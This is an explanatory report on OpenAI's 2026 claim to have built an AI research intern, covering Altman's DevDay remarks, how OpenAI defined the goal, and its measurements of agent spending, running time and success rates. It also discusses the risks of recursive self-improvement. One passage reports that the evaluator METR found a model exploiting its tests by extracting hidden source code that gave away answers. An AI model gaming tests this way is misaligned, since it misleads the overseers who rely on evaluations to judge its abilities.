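# Sam Altman's "We now have an AI research intern" remarks at OpenAI DevDay, September 2026

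## The goal OpenAI set in October 2025

OpenAI is the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT and the GPT series of AI models. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. On September 29, 2026, at DevDay, its annual conference for programmers who build products on its models, chief executive Sam Altman said the company now had an AI research intern. OpenAI had already announced this in a post on September 6. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the goal of having such an intern public in a livestream on October 28, 2025.

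The "intern" is an agent, an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. A coding agent asked to fix a bug reads the relevant files, changes some lines, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, sometimes for hours. OpenAI's coding agent is Codex.

### Why a company would automate AI research

Most of the daily work in AI research is building and running experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September 6 post, describes what it takes to get one improvement into a model. Researchers think up a change and write evaluations, which are tests of how well a model performs. They write software to try the change at scale, and look for bugs and unsafe behavior while the model trains. If the idea works, they build it into one of the company's main training runs. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. The research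 group Epoch AI, whose scheme OpenAI borrows, divides the same job into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

A human research intern, typically a doctoral student spending a few months at a company, does part of this work. Someone more senior has an idea, and the intern writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. Agents had begun to take over that part well before September 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports on an interview Pachocki gave to MIT Technology Review in March 2026, in which he said that experiments that used to take him a week of coding now take AI a weekend. He had typed all his code by hand until about a year earlier, and he still would not let the model design a whole complex system.

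Saving researchers' time is reason enough to automate research, but AI companies have another reason, because their researchers work on making AI better. If AI systems do part of that research, the improved systems can do a larger part of the next round, and so on. This is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information wrote the day after the livestream that an automated AI researcher had long been the "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. She gave it as one reason why OpenAI had worked so hard on its models' coding ability, since a model that codes well can run experiments.

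In *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published on the same day as its September post, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI steers its research toward RSI because he believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that greatly speeding up the field in the short term may well be the wrong thing for researchers to do collectively. OpenAI's post also argues that an automated AI researcher could improve safety by working on alignment and helping to build defenses against dangerous AI. Alignment is the problem of getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. But the same system would speed up the work that makes alignment urgent. OpenAI concedes that safety may not keep pace, and that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely.

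### What Altman and Pachocki said

The livestream came on the day OpenAI completed a corporate restructuring that left a nonprofit foundation in control of a for-profit public benefit corporation. Altman opened by promising to be unusually open about internal research goals. The full transcript, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), matters here because some press reports of the event differed from what the two men said.

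Before stating the goals, Pachocki described measuring progress by how long the tasks a model can do would take a person. He said current models could do tasks that take a person about five hours, and that this figure was rising quickly. He expected it to keep rising, partly through better algorithms and partly by letting models spend far more computing power thinking about each problem. He thought it would be reasonable to use entire data centers for problems that really matter, such as scientific breakthroughs.

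He said OpenAI was planning for "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026, which would use a significant amount of computing power. For March 2028, it was looking toward "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", which he also called a fully automated AI researcher. He warned that the dates might be quite wrong.

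A few minutes later, Altman restated both goals more loosely, saying he thought it plausible that OpenAI would have "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" by the first date and a "legitimate AI researcher" by the second. "We have set goals and missed them miserably before," he said. *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes his recap on X, where he added that OpenAI might "totally fail". He also gave the scale of the hardware as hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models.

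In 2025, the pair described the intern as a system that would make human researchers faster, and the automated researcher as one that would complete larger projects by itself.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East misattributed a line to Pachocki, quoting him as saying that the AI researcher was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI". Those words appear nowhere in the transcript. They come from TechCrunch's report of the event, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* (Bellan, 2025), where the reporter added them between dashes in a sentence that goes on to quote Pachocki. The reporter was describing the 2028 system, but the clarification is correct and applies equally to the intern, since OpenAI was talking about software, not hiring.

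An audience member asked when AGI would happen. Pachocki answered that people would probably look back on these years as the transition. He and his colleagues had once pictured AGI as a single point in time, but had come to see it as more continuous. Altman agreed, and said the term had become "hugely overloaded". He thought it much more useful to announce the goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, "and define what that means", than to look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* was among the press reports that covered the answer.

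Setting a dated target makes sense because people have argued for years without agreeing on what would count as AGI, whereas it can be clear that a company has missed a date. But this works only if someone defines the target, and Altman did not go on to define either the researcher or the intern.

### How precise the goal was

Palazzolo called the forecast "very specific", and its two dates were, but it contained very little else that could be checked. During the hour-long session, neither Altman nor Pachocki named a test the intern would have to pass, a score it would have to reach, or anyone outside OpenAI who would decide whether it had met the goal. Pachocki had just introduced task length as a measure, but he didn't give a number of hours for the intern. "Meaningfully accelerate our researchers" could in principle be measured by comparing researchers' output with and without the system,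 but he gave no baseline or effect size. "Intern-level" is hardly more precise, since interns differ so much. Later in the session, Altman described the September 2026 goal even more vaguely, as a realistic shot at "a tremendously important step forward in capability".

Press reports added some of the missing detail. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, wrote in eWeek that the 2028 system would conduct original research from start to finish, which is a fair but generous reading of Pachocki's phrase. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East went further, reporting that Pachocki said the near-term aim was to prove that the intern could handle "end-to-end work packages" and reliably propose follow-on experiments. That would have been a real and demanding criterion, but the transcript of the livestream has no such statement, so it would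 be unfair to hold OpenAI to it based on that event.

In the March 2026 interview, before OpenAI declared success, Pachocki described the intern as a system to which one can delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days", as quoted by The Decoder. This finally indicated roughly how long the intern's tasks would be. If "a few days" means three eight-hour days, that is nearly five times the five hours he had given for the models of October 2025.

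That spring, the host of the podcast *Unsupervised Learning* asked Pachocki how he would know when OpenAI had reached the milestone, and whether he would look at a particular workflow. The Transcript Desk published a copyedited version of the exchange in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. Pachocki replied that an intern differs from a fully automated researcher in how long it can work on its own and how specific its instructions have to be. He expected a system that year that could take a particular idea for improving a model, or a request to run an evaluation differently, and carry it out, but not one that could act on an order like "Go solve alignment". Anyone wanting to build something larger would still have to supervise the system and have the overall vision of which pieces fit together.

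He sounded confident. OpenAI already used Codex for most of its coding, which he took as a clear signal that the company was on track, and he thought it had the pieces and mostly needed to put them together. He did not say how often a system must succeed to meet the goal, so one that finishes only one three-day task in ten would fit his description. He also did not say how much help a person may give along the way.

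When OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that the intern handles well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, it was repeating a definition Pachocki had been giving for about half a year. But the emphasis had changed since the October 2025 livestream, when the goal was an intern that would make researchers meaningfully faster. By the spring, the goal was an intern that could do a certain kind of task. A system might do such tasks without speeding researchers up much, for example if checking its work took as long as doing it. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026), a response to the September 6 post, observed that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

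### Noam Brown's remark in July 2026

The main public sign that OpenAI thought it was close to this goal came in July 2026, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. Palazzolo of The Information asked Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, whether the company was making progress toward its automated research intern. Brown said that for most tasks he would choose GPT-5.6, the company's latest announced model, over a human research intern. Palazzolo saw this as potentially bad news for the young PhDs lining up at OpenAI's booth, since human internships at the company were likely to become scarce.

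The headline on her article had Brown saying that GPT-5.6 is better at AI research than most human interns. The remark she reports in the text is narrower. Brown states a preference for the model on most tasks, and the remaining tasks might be the ones that matter most in research. A researcher could also prefer the model because it starts at once and works through the night, even where a good student would do the job better. Brown's preference is still some evidence, since he works with these models and knows what work interns do at a lab, but it should be discounted because he is talking about his employer's product.

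OpenAI's formal assessment that month was more restrained. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report dated July 9, stated that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. This does not contradict Brown, because a model can be more useful than an intern without reaching that threshold, which OpenAI uses to help decide what safeguards a model needs.

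A small study from the same month gives a better idea of the agents' limits. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave leading agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS machine learning conference. The agents had six days, access to GPUs and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had written the original papers graded the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. They misjudged what a publishable result looks like, failed to abandon dead ends, drifted from their instructions and responded unimaginatively when the research design turned out to be flawed. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a version of the model Brown was praising, reproduced nearly all of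 these failures.

Two papers is a small sample, and the graders were judging attempts at their own questions. The test was also harder than anything Pachocki had promised for 2026, and plenty of human interns would fail to produce a publishable paper alone in six days. But the agents failed where Pachocki's account of the intern would predict. They could finish a specified piece of engineering, but when given an open question they could not tell a promising direction from a poor one. Brown's preference is consistent with that if most of the work a lab gives its interns is engineering.

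## What Altman and Tejal Patwardhan said on stage

OpenAI had announced its research intern 23 days before Altman took the stage at DevDay in San Francisco on September 29, 2026. Cawley (2026) covered the announcement for TechRadar on September 10 in *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, under a headline that described the intern as doing "menial tasks". The keynote was mostly about new products, which did not include the intern.

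### The passage about the intern

Altman told 2,500 developers that OpenAI had predicted a year earlier that it would have an AI research intern within 12 months. "A few weeks ago we reached that goal," he said. "We now have an AI research intern." The wording comes from Constantin (2026), *We now have an AI research intern*, which The Next Web published the same day.

Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead for post-training at OpenAI, followed him on stage. In post-training, a company takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it to follow instructions and do useful work. Patwardhan said that OpenAI's models can now finish over a third of day-long research tasks without human help. She also said that they had helped solve more than 100 math problems that had been open for decades.

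Constantin quotes Altman's two short sentences and paraphrases the rest of the passage, including both of Patwardhan's statements, so words like "predicted" and "help" may be the reporter's. "Day-long" is also ambiguous. It presumably refers to tasks that would take a skilled person a day, not an agent, since OpenAI usually measures task length that way.

The intern passage probably came fairly late in the keynote. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* ("Record of OpenAI's annual launch event"), by the Chinese technology outlet 赛博禅心 (2026), recounts the event in order. Altman started with three things Codex users had been asking for: a Linux version, projects that span several folders, and a way to use Codex from a phone. He then introduced Dots, OpenAI's new always-on agents, and ChatGPT Space, a shared workspace. Holly Li, from the product team, followed with a live demonstration of how teams at OpenAI use Dots.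 The intern doesn't come up in that part of the account. Altman ended the keynote with his remarks about a Renaissance, so the intern passage most likely came between Li's demonstration and those remarks. However, 赛博禅心 was covering product launches and may have left out the passage because it didn't include one.

### How the remarks compare with the record

Altman's dates were slightly off, since he and Pachocki had set the goal eleven months before DevDay, not a full 12. By OpenAI's own judgment, it still reached the goal on time.

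"A few weeks ago" fits the post of September 6, when OpenAI announced the milestone. It's hard to say when OpenAI reached it, because nobody had named a test in advance.

If Altman did say that OpenAI had "predicted" the intern, he made the forecast sound firmer than it was, since he and Pachocki had both hedged it in 2025. But their hedges were about whether OpenAI would build the intern in time, and Altman had no reason to repeat them if he thought it had.

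More importantly, the 2025 goal was an intern that would speed up OpenAI's researchers, but Constantin reports no claim from either speaker about how much faster those researchers now work. Patwardhan's figure for day-long tasks is about what the models can finish, in line with Pachocki's later account of the intern.

OpenAI's written definition limits the intern to well-defined tasks done under human direction. Neither speaker repeated those limits in the remarks Constantin reports, but a short news story could easily have left them out, so this is weak evidence that Altman and Patwardhan did not mention them. The word "intern" also implies some of this, since interns are junior and supervised. Still, a developer who had not read the September 6 post would have had to infer the limits from that word, and next heard that the models finish long tasks with no human help.

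"Under human direction" and "no human help" can both be true if a researcher chooses a task, writes careful instructions, starts the agent and then leaves it alone until it stops. On this reading, Patwardhan's figure counts the tasks where nobody had to step in after the start. It doesn't mean that the models decide what to research. An explanation of this would have been useful to the audience of 2,500, but Constantin doesn't report one.

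If the models complete somewhat more than a third of day-long tasks unaided, as Patwardhan said, they fail or need a person to step in on most of them. Patwardhan did not present this limit as a warning. How informative the figure is depends on how OpenAI chose the tasks and judged the results.

The math statement is less relevant. It is evidence of what OpenAI's models can do in general, but only indirect evidence that OpenAI has a research intern. "Helped solve" could mean anything from finding the whole proof to checking one step of it. Even if the models did most of the work on all 100 problems, that would show that they are very good at mathematics, whereas the job OpenAI had described for the intern consists largely of writing code and running experiments on AI models. An open problem in mathematics also usually has a precise statement, and the hard part is finding the idea, while an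 intern is normally given a task after someone else has had the idea.

Altman did not give the system a product name in the words that Constantin quotes. Constantin also reports no mention of which model it runs on, and no offer to let developers use it. The 25 launches that 赛博禅心 counted do not include the intern. Scribner (2026) left it out of the top five in the Axios article *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*, as did Shipper (2026) in *Vibe Check*, a review for the technology newsletter Every. The introduction to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) highlights agents that can take on "ongoing responsibilities", which means Dots, and does not mention the intern.

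### Dots and the other launches

They could have a Dot instead. It would be easy to confuse the two, since both are agents that can write and test code and Altman presented them in the same keynote.

A Dot appears in ChatGPT as a small cartoon character that the user picks and names. It has its own computer and browser in the cloud, so it keeps working when the user's laptop is closed. The user decides which apps it can access. It can then follow email and workplace chat, ask the user questions, and work on several projects at once. Pro and Business Premium subscribers could use Dots from the day of the keynote. "I have been waiting for this product for years," Altman said, according to Constantin.

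According to 赛博禅心, Altman pitched Dots as something people could trust with a whole responsibility, as they would a dependable engineer or a chief of staff, rather than mainly as a way to book flights. One example was watching incoming bug reports, testing and fixing the bugs, and drafting the changes for review. Another was finding out why an app was slow, fixing it, and showing how much faster it had become. He also described a harder case, moving an app off an old programming interface before the interface's owner shuts it down, which requires the Dot to trace every piece of code that depends on it.

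These are real engineering jobs, and some closely resemble the work OpenAI gives its intern, though the Dots have more senior job titles. The two differ in who the work is for and what it is meant to produce. A Dot looks after one customer's affairs, with no natural end point, and succeeds if the customer has less to worry about. OpenAI's intern does specific research tasks for the company's own researchers, such as testing a change to a model, and succeeds if the experiment is done properly. OpenAI cares about the intern because its work may lead to better AI models, whereas rescheduling a customer's job interview would not.

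When its owner isn't using it, a Dot reads through the owner's connected apps to look for things it could do. According to 赛博禅心, OpenAI calls this "proactive research", a different use of "research" that adds to the confusion. While it does this, the Dot has read-only tools and cannot send messages or change anything.

Shipper had tested a Dot for several days before the keynote. It sorted his messages and warned him that a new flight would clash with a meeting request he hadn't read yet. It also dropped messages, had trouble with permissions, and often could not connect to the browser inside ChatGPT. He used it all the time but still advised most readers to wait a week or two. The intern is a separate system with a different job, so how well a Dot handles email is not evidence for or against Altman's research claim.

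The other launches had even less to do with AI research. GPT-6.1 Sol is a cheaper model that, according to 赛博禅心, comes close to GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. A new service tier, Ultrafast, runs Astra up to eight times faster for six times the standard price, and a new $500 subscription includes it. With the Decisions API, a model picks one of a fixed set of options that a company gives it, such as approving or rejecting a request. Codex can now run in the cloud, so a programmer can start a task on one device and check on it from another. OpenAI also released the code of the agent framework that Codex and Dots run on. The framework is perhaps the closest of the day's announcements to something a developer could use to build a research agent, though 赛博禅心 list it as a Codex update and don't connect it to the intern.

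### What Altman left out about safety

Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which Altman called OpenAI's best-aligned model, according to 赛博禅心. The day before, OpenAI had said it was holding back the model's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its own researchers had raised. Huamani (2026), in *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that Altman did not address the decision on stage.

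He had discussed it earlier that day in an interview with CNBC. Constantin quotes him as saying there that "alignment, safety, monitoring, security have to stay way ahead of capabilities". He said GPT-6.1 Astra was a little worse on a few of the company's evaluations, and attributed the decision to shelve it to an "abundance of caution".

Altman had just discussed the news on CNBC, so it would be unfair to say he was hiding it. What he said there bears directly on the intern, because OpenAI had conceded in its September 6 post that safety may not keep pace with automated research. The developers in the room heard that OpenAI had reached its goal, but press reports don't indicate that they heard about this concession.

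### A Renaissance, not an industrial revolution

Altman closed by describing what he wants AI to become, and reporters recorded different parts of his remarks. Constantin reports him saying that the future could be "more like a Renaissance than an industrial revolution" if people handle AI well. In Huamani's report, which gives the fullest English version, Altman says that AI at its best does not turn people into "cogs in a giant machine, ever whirring faster and faster". He added, "There are some parts of life that we cannot and should not automate." He said AI should instead give people more power over their own lives and more tools to create, learn and discover.

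Altman also said, more bluntly, that people often talk about AI as a new industrial revolution, and that he finds this rather unpleasant. The remark appears in CNN Chile's *CEO de OpenAI defiende que la IA impulsará un nuevo Renacimiento* (2026). The Spanish news agency EFE reported it in Spanish, so his English wording may have been slightly different.

This was a prepared theme. OpenAI used nearly the same image in its recap that day, writing of "a new renaissance of creativity and discovery". Moore (2026) reported in *The rate of change has really been astonishing*, for TechRadar, that Altman was still using it two months later at a conference held by Amazon's cloud business.

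This theme is slightly at odds with the intern. Altman lists discovery among the things AI should help people do, and OpenAI is automating part of it. The two are compatible as long as the intern stays within OpenAI's definition. A researcher has an idea, an agent does the days of coding needed to test it, and the researcher is free to think of another. Used that way, the intern is a tool for discovery. That is harder to say of the automated AI researcher OpenAI wants next, which would take over much more of the work. Altman doesn't name the parts of life he thinks nobody should automate in any of these reports, but given OpenAI's plans, AI research can't be one of them.

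## How OpenAI defined and measured a research intern

OpenAI's September 6 post includes limits that press reports of the keynote left out. In it, OpenAI defines the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says it has reached the goal "according to our measurements" and presents data on how its researchers work with agents. Most of the data measure how much the researchers use agents, and only one set directly measures whether the agents succeed.

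### What the definition covers

"Research intern" is best read as a level of ability that OpenAI thinks the coding agents its researchers already use have reached, rather than as a single program launched in September. OpenAI doesn't name a model or product as the intern, and all its data are about those agents.

A task is well-defined if someone can state in advance what has to happen and can recognize when it's done. Rerunning an evaluation with a longer time limit, fixing a broken data pipeline, or watching a training run for faults would qualify, but finding a better way to train models would not. The clause therefore leaves out choosing what to study. It also leaves out defining the task, which can be the harder part. A researcher might spend two days turning a hunch into a precise specification that an agent then carries out in an afternoon.

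"Under human direction" is looser. It covers both a researcher who writes one paragraph of instructions and comes back the next morning and one who corrects the agent every ten minutes. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which introduced the six-phase scheme that OpenAI borrows, rates how far AI has automated a task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. OpenAI's wording fits both levels, although working with AI is very different at each.

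The press had at times expected more independence than this. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), MIT Technology Review's article based on the March interview with Pachocki, gave the September goal as an "autonomous AI research intern". OpenAI's definition doesn't include the word "autonomous", but Altman and Pachocki didn't call the intern autonomous when they set the goal in 2025 either, so it would be wrong to say OpenAI quietly dropped the word.

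The last clause is the most impressive but also the weakest, because of the word "including". Like Pachocki's description in the spring, it sets no success rate, so a system that mostly does half-hour tasks and occasionally completes a three-day one would satisfy it.

OpenAI's definition includes work that would take a person "a few days", but the longest tasks for which it states a result in words would take four to eight hours. If "a few days" means three eight-hour days, the definition extends to 24 hours of skilled work, three times the top of that range. Agents may well be able to do some tasks of that length, but OpenAI gives no success rate for them.

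### Spending on agents

OpenAI's first measurement is the dollar value of the tokens that each researcher's agents use in a day. Tokens are short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies charge by the token. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean forum for AI developers, gives the median from OpenAI's chart as $0 in the first week of January and $601 in mid-August.

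These are API prices, the prices an outside customer would pay. The Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) says researchers were "burning" these sums in computing costs, but OpenAI's own cost of running its models is presumably lower.

If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day each, they add at least $700 to the average across the whole organization. The next 40 percent use at least $600 each, which adds at least another $240. The average must therefore be at least $940, well above the median of $600. Some very heavy users raise the totals OpenAI reports in the post, and the typical researcher may work rather differently.

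OpenAI uses "researcher" broadly, for anyone in its research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. If those people use agents less than the people running experiments, the median for researchers in the ordinary sense would be higher than $600. The data also miss some agent use because the tools change quickly.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) described the median line as staying near zero through February, reaching about $50 by April and $150 by June, then flattening before rising sharply in late July. His best guess was that OpenAI's staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, researchers may have handed over more work because the new model was better at it, or they may have done about the same amount with a model that costs more per token. Probably both happened, but the dollar figure doesn't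 show how much each contributed.

Spending shows that agents have become part of researchers' daily work. People rarely keep using a tool this heavily if it wastes their time, though heavy use is weaker evidence here because researchers presumably don't pay the bill themselves. But spending doesn't measure whether the work succeeds, since a researcher can just as easily spend $600 on an experiment that fails.

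### The 3.1 agent-workdays

The number that got the most attention compares how long agents run with how long people work. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays, or 24.8 agent-hours, for every eight-hour human workday. Before June 2026, agents had run for less time in total than people worked.

A single agent running day and night would log 24 hours, so 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays is equivalent to about one agent running continuously for each researcher. If the total includes weekends, it is equivalent to less than one. A person working 40 hours a week would be matched with 124 agent-hours, while one agent running nonstop for the week would log 168.

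OpenAI counted the hours its agents ran, so an agent that spends six hours going in circles adds six hours to the total. Kahn opened his article by writing that the agents produce "more than three days of research output" for every day OpenAI's human researchers work, a claim OpenAI didn't make. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, gives the example of a researcher whose four agents together run for about 25 hours. The running time is the same whether they produce five useful pieces of work, produce three useful ones and two dead ends, or spend much of the time retrying things that failed. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* accurately describes the figure as how much work OpenAI is handing to agents, as opposed to how many researchers they could replace.

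The figure could also understate what agents do. An agent can sometimes write in ten minutes what would take a programmer a day, and OpenAI would count that as ten minutes. If OpenAI's agents did the same work twice as fast, the 3.1 figure would fall by half, even though researchers would be better off. Agent-workdays therefore don't convert to human workdays at a fixed rate, and 3.1 can't be treated as an upper or lower limit on how much the agents contribute.

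OpenAI also found that a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once. It counts each person's daily peak and includes subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to split up a job. A researcher could therefore reach four with a single request, if the agent that receives it starts three subagents for a few minutes. The measure still helps explain how running time could grow so fast in a few months, because an organization can start more agents much faster than it can hire people. A researcher with several agents at work also spends more of the day checking results and less typing code.

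### Code, experiments and requests for help

Spending and running time are inputs. OpenAI made this explicit in its follow-up post of November 18, which lists agent use under "inputs" and code and experiments under "outputs".

In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were contributing code faster, and that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since it began counting in January 2025. The experiment count is a more direct measure of research, since running experiments is a large part of research. OpenAI notes that the rise coincided with greater use of Codex, and also that its available computing power has grown significantly since 2025. With more computing power, researchers could have run more experiments even without coding agents. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much of the rise comes from each.

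More experiments also don't necessarily produce more knowledge. A researcher who needs a week to set up an experiment thinks hard about whether it's worth running, but if an agent can set it up overnight, the researcher may as well try ten, including several that are unlikely to work. That can be a sensible way to do research, but the tenth experiment is probably worth less than the first. According to Popular AI, to settle the matter OpenAI would have to measure how many of the extra experiments are valid, how many hold up in evaluation, how many change what a researcher does next, and how many end up improving a model.

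OpenAI gives another reason why overall progress won't keep pace with these numbers. As agents take over the tasks that are easiest to automate, the remaining tasks take up more of researchers' time and begin to limit the overall pace. For example, a ten-day project might involve six days of coding and four days of deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If agents cut the coding to one day, the project takes five days, so a sixfold speedup in coding makes the project only twice as fast. Even instant coding would save just one more day. Computing power can also limit the pace, because an experiment that needs a thousand GPUs has to wait until they are free, however quickly an agent wrote the code.

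The most persuasive indirect evidence is that OpenAI's researchers now ask their colleagues for less technical help. The number of new posts per day has fallen in the internal channel where they ask other teams for help, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by humans. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments saw fewer people attend in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. (Kahn overstates this by saying that several teams stopped.) Researchers were free to keep asking their colleagues, so the fact that many stopped suggests the agents' answers were usually good enough. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone grading the agents' work, but it only covers troubleshooting, which is a support job, whereas OpenAI's definition of the intern is about research tasks.

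### What researchers hand over

Epoch AI designed its scheme to list everything the job of AI research involves. Forecasters who want to know when AI will automate that job tend to extrapolate things that are easy to measure, such as computing power or scores on coding tests, which cover only part of it. Epoch AI calls this problem streetlighting, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that's where he can see.

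Epoch AI modeled its task list on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs in the US economy and the tasks in each. Economists use O\*NET to study automation, but it is far too coarse for this purpose. The first task it lists for computer and information research scientists is to analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI broke its six phases into more than sixty tasks, splitting any task whose parts AI might plausibly automate at very different times. The "run" phase, for example, has separate tasks for monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of machines healthy, and keeping models available to users.

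When Epoch AI published the list in June 2026, it suggested using it to sort a company's internal records of AI use. OpenAI did this less than three months later, classifying the tokens from its researchers' coding agents and comparing January with August. Every category had grown. In January, most of the work was writing code for research and infrastructure. Notable increases outside coding included technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total.

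This is good evidence that agents have moved beyond writing code. It's weaker evidence that people still do the planning, because tokens are a poor measure of planning. A decision to drop one line of research and double the computing power for another may be the most important thing a lab does all month, yet it fits in a sentence, while the code to carry it out may run to thousands of lines. Even if an agent made every such decision at OpenAI, planning would probably be a small share of its tokens. OpenAI says separately that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but the token chart can't confirm it.

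OpenAI used Epoch AI's phases but not its 0-to-5 ratings, so OpenAI's chart shows which phases agents work in but not how much of each task they take over. The ratings would have been closer to OpenAI's definition, though Epoch AI admits they are quite subjective. Epoch AI also calls the whole list a first attempt and warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble how people do research now, which a list of human tasks would miss.

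### How often the agents succeed

To measure whether agents complete the tasks researchers give them, OpenAI used what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI agent that can take several steps to investigate a case before categorizing it. OpenAI applied it to tasks for which it could find a "ground truth" outcome, meaning a fact that shows whether the task succeeded. It grouped the tasks by how long it estimated each would have taken a person. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups.

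Using an AI judge is practical because researchers run far more sessions, many of them hours long, than a team of people could read. But an AI judge can make the same mistakes as the agent it is judging, such as accepting a confident final report on flawed work. Looking for a ground truth outcome partly guards against this. OpenAI's post doesn't say how often the classifier agrees with the researcher who set the task, which would be the obvious check.

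OpenAI's charts exclude every task whose outcome the classifier labeled uncertain. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, notes that this limits how broadly readers can interpret the results. For example, if 45 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 30 clearly failed and 25 were uncertain, the reported success rate would be 45 out of 75, or 60 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 45 to 70 percent. It is hard to guess whether the exclusion raises or lowers the reported rate, because a session may lack a clear outcome either when a researcher gives up on it or when the answer is useful but open-ended.

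Rules like this can greatly change a result. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the independent evaluator METR found that Sol sometimes exploited its tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the answer. METR estimated that Sol could handle tasks of 11.3 hours if it counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates reliable.

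OpenAI also removed any point on the success chart with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. This is ordinary good practice, since a rate based on a dozen sessions would be unreliable, and one heavy user could dominate it. But long tasks probably have the fewest sessions, so the rule is most likely to remove the multi-day tasks that make the definition impressive.

OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention, meaning a correction or instruction from a person while the agent was working. OpenAI explained that agents still need significant steering, and need more of it as tasks get more complex.

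Simple arithmetic helps explain this. Suppose an agent has only a 10 percent chance of needing help in each hour of work. Its chance of finishing a seven-hour task without help is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 percent, so it needs help slightly more than half the time. Longer tasks also have more points where the instructions turn out to be ambiguous, and an uncaught mistake in the second hour can ruin the next five.

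OpenAI counts tasks with one or more interventions, so telling the agent to "use the newer dataset" counts the same as spotting that it has been testing the wrong model. Human interns get this sort of help all the time, as Gear Live's article on the post also noted. The six-month window also combines early months with later ones, when the agents were better.

Even so, success is easy to confuse with unaided completion. If a hypothetical 60 percent of these longer tasks succeeded, and more than half of the successes needed a person, then agents completed fewer than 30 percent unaided. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* reports similar figures from OpenAI, which later estimated that agents completed 13 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided in March and 35 percent in October.

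Another problem is that the success data stop in July, while the striking figures for spending and running time come from mid-August, after the late-July jump. If Willison is right about the cause of that jump, most of the success data are from before researchers had the model that caused it. The agents OpenAI had when it declared success in September may have been better than its published success data suggest, but the September post isn't enough to establish that.

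### Whether OpenAI could have missed the goal

OpenAI writes that it reached the goal by its own measurements, but it doesn't identify any one measurement as the test. The post also gives no threshold for reaching the goal, such as a minimum success rate, number of hours or gain in speed.

The goal still had some meaning. In January, the median researcher hardly used coding agents, and a claim by OpenAI to have a research intern would have been clearly false. By August, the median researcher was using hundreds of dollars' worth of agent work a day, and the claim was defensible. But OpenAI could choose when to make it, and a company that wanted to meet a September deadline would be tempted to find that the agents were good enough by then.

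One possible test was the research speed-up that Pachocki had made the goal in 2025. In the September post, OpenAI uses nearly his words when it says its findings are consistent with many staff members' impression that agentic tools are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". Their impression is worth considering because they do research every day, but they also set the goal and would like to have met it.

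### OpenAI as its own examiner

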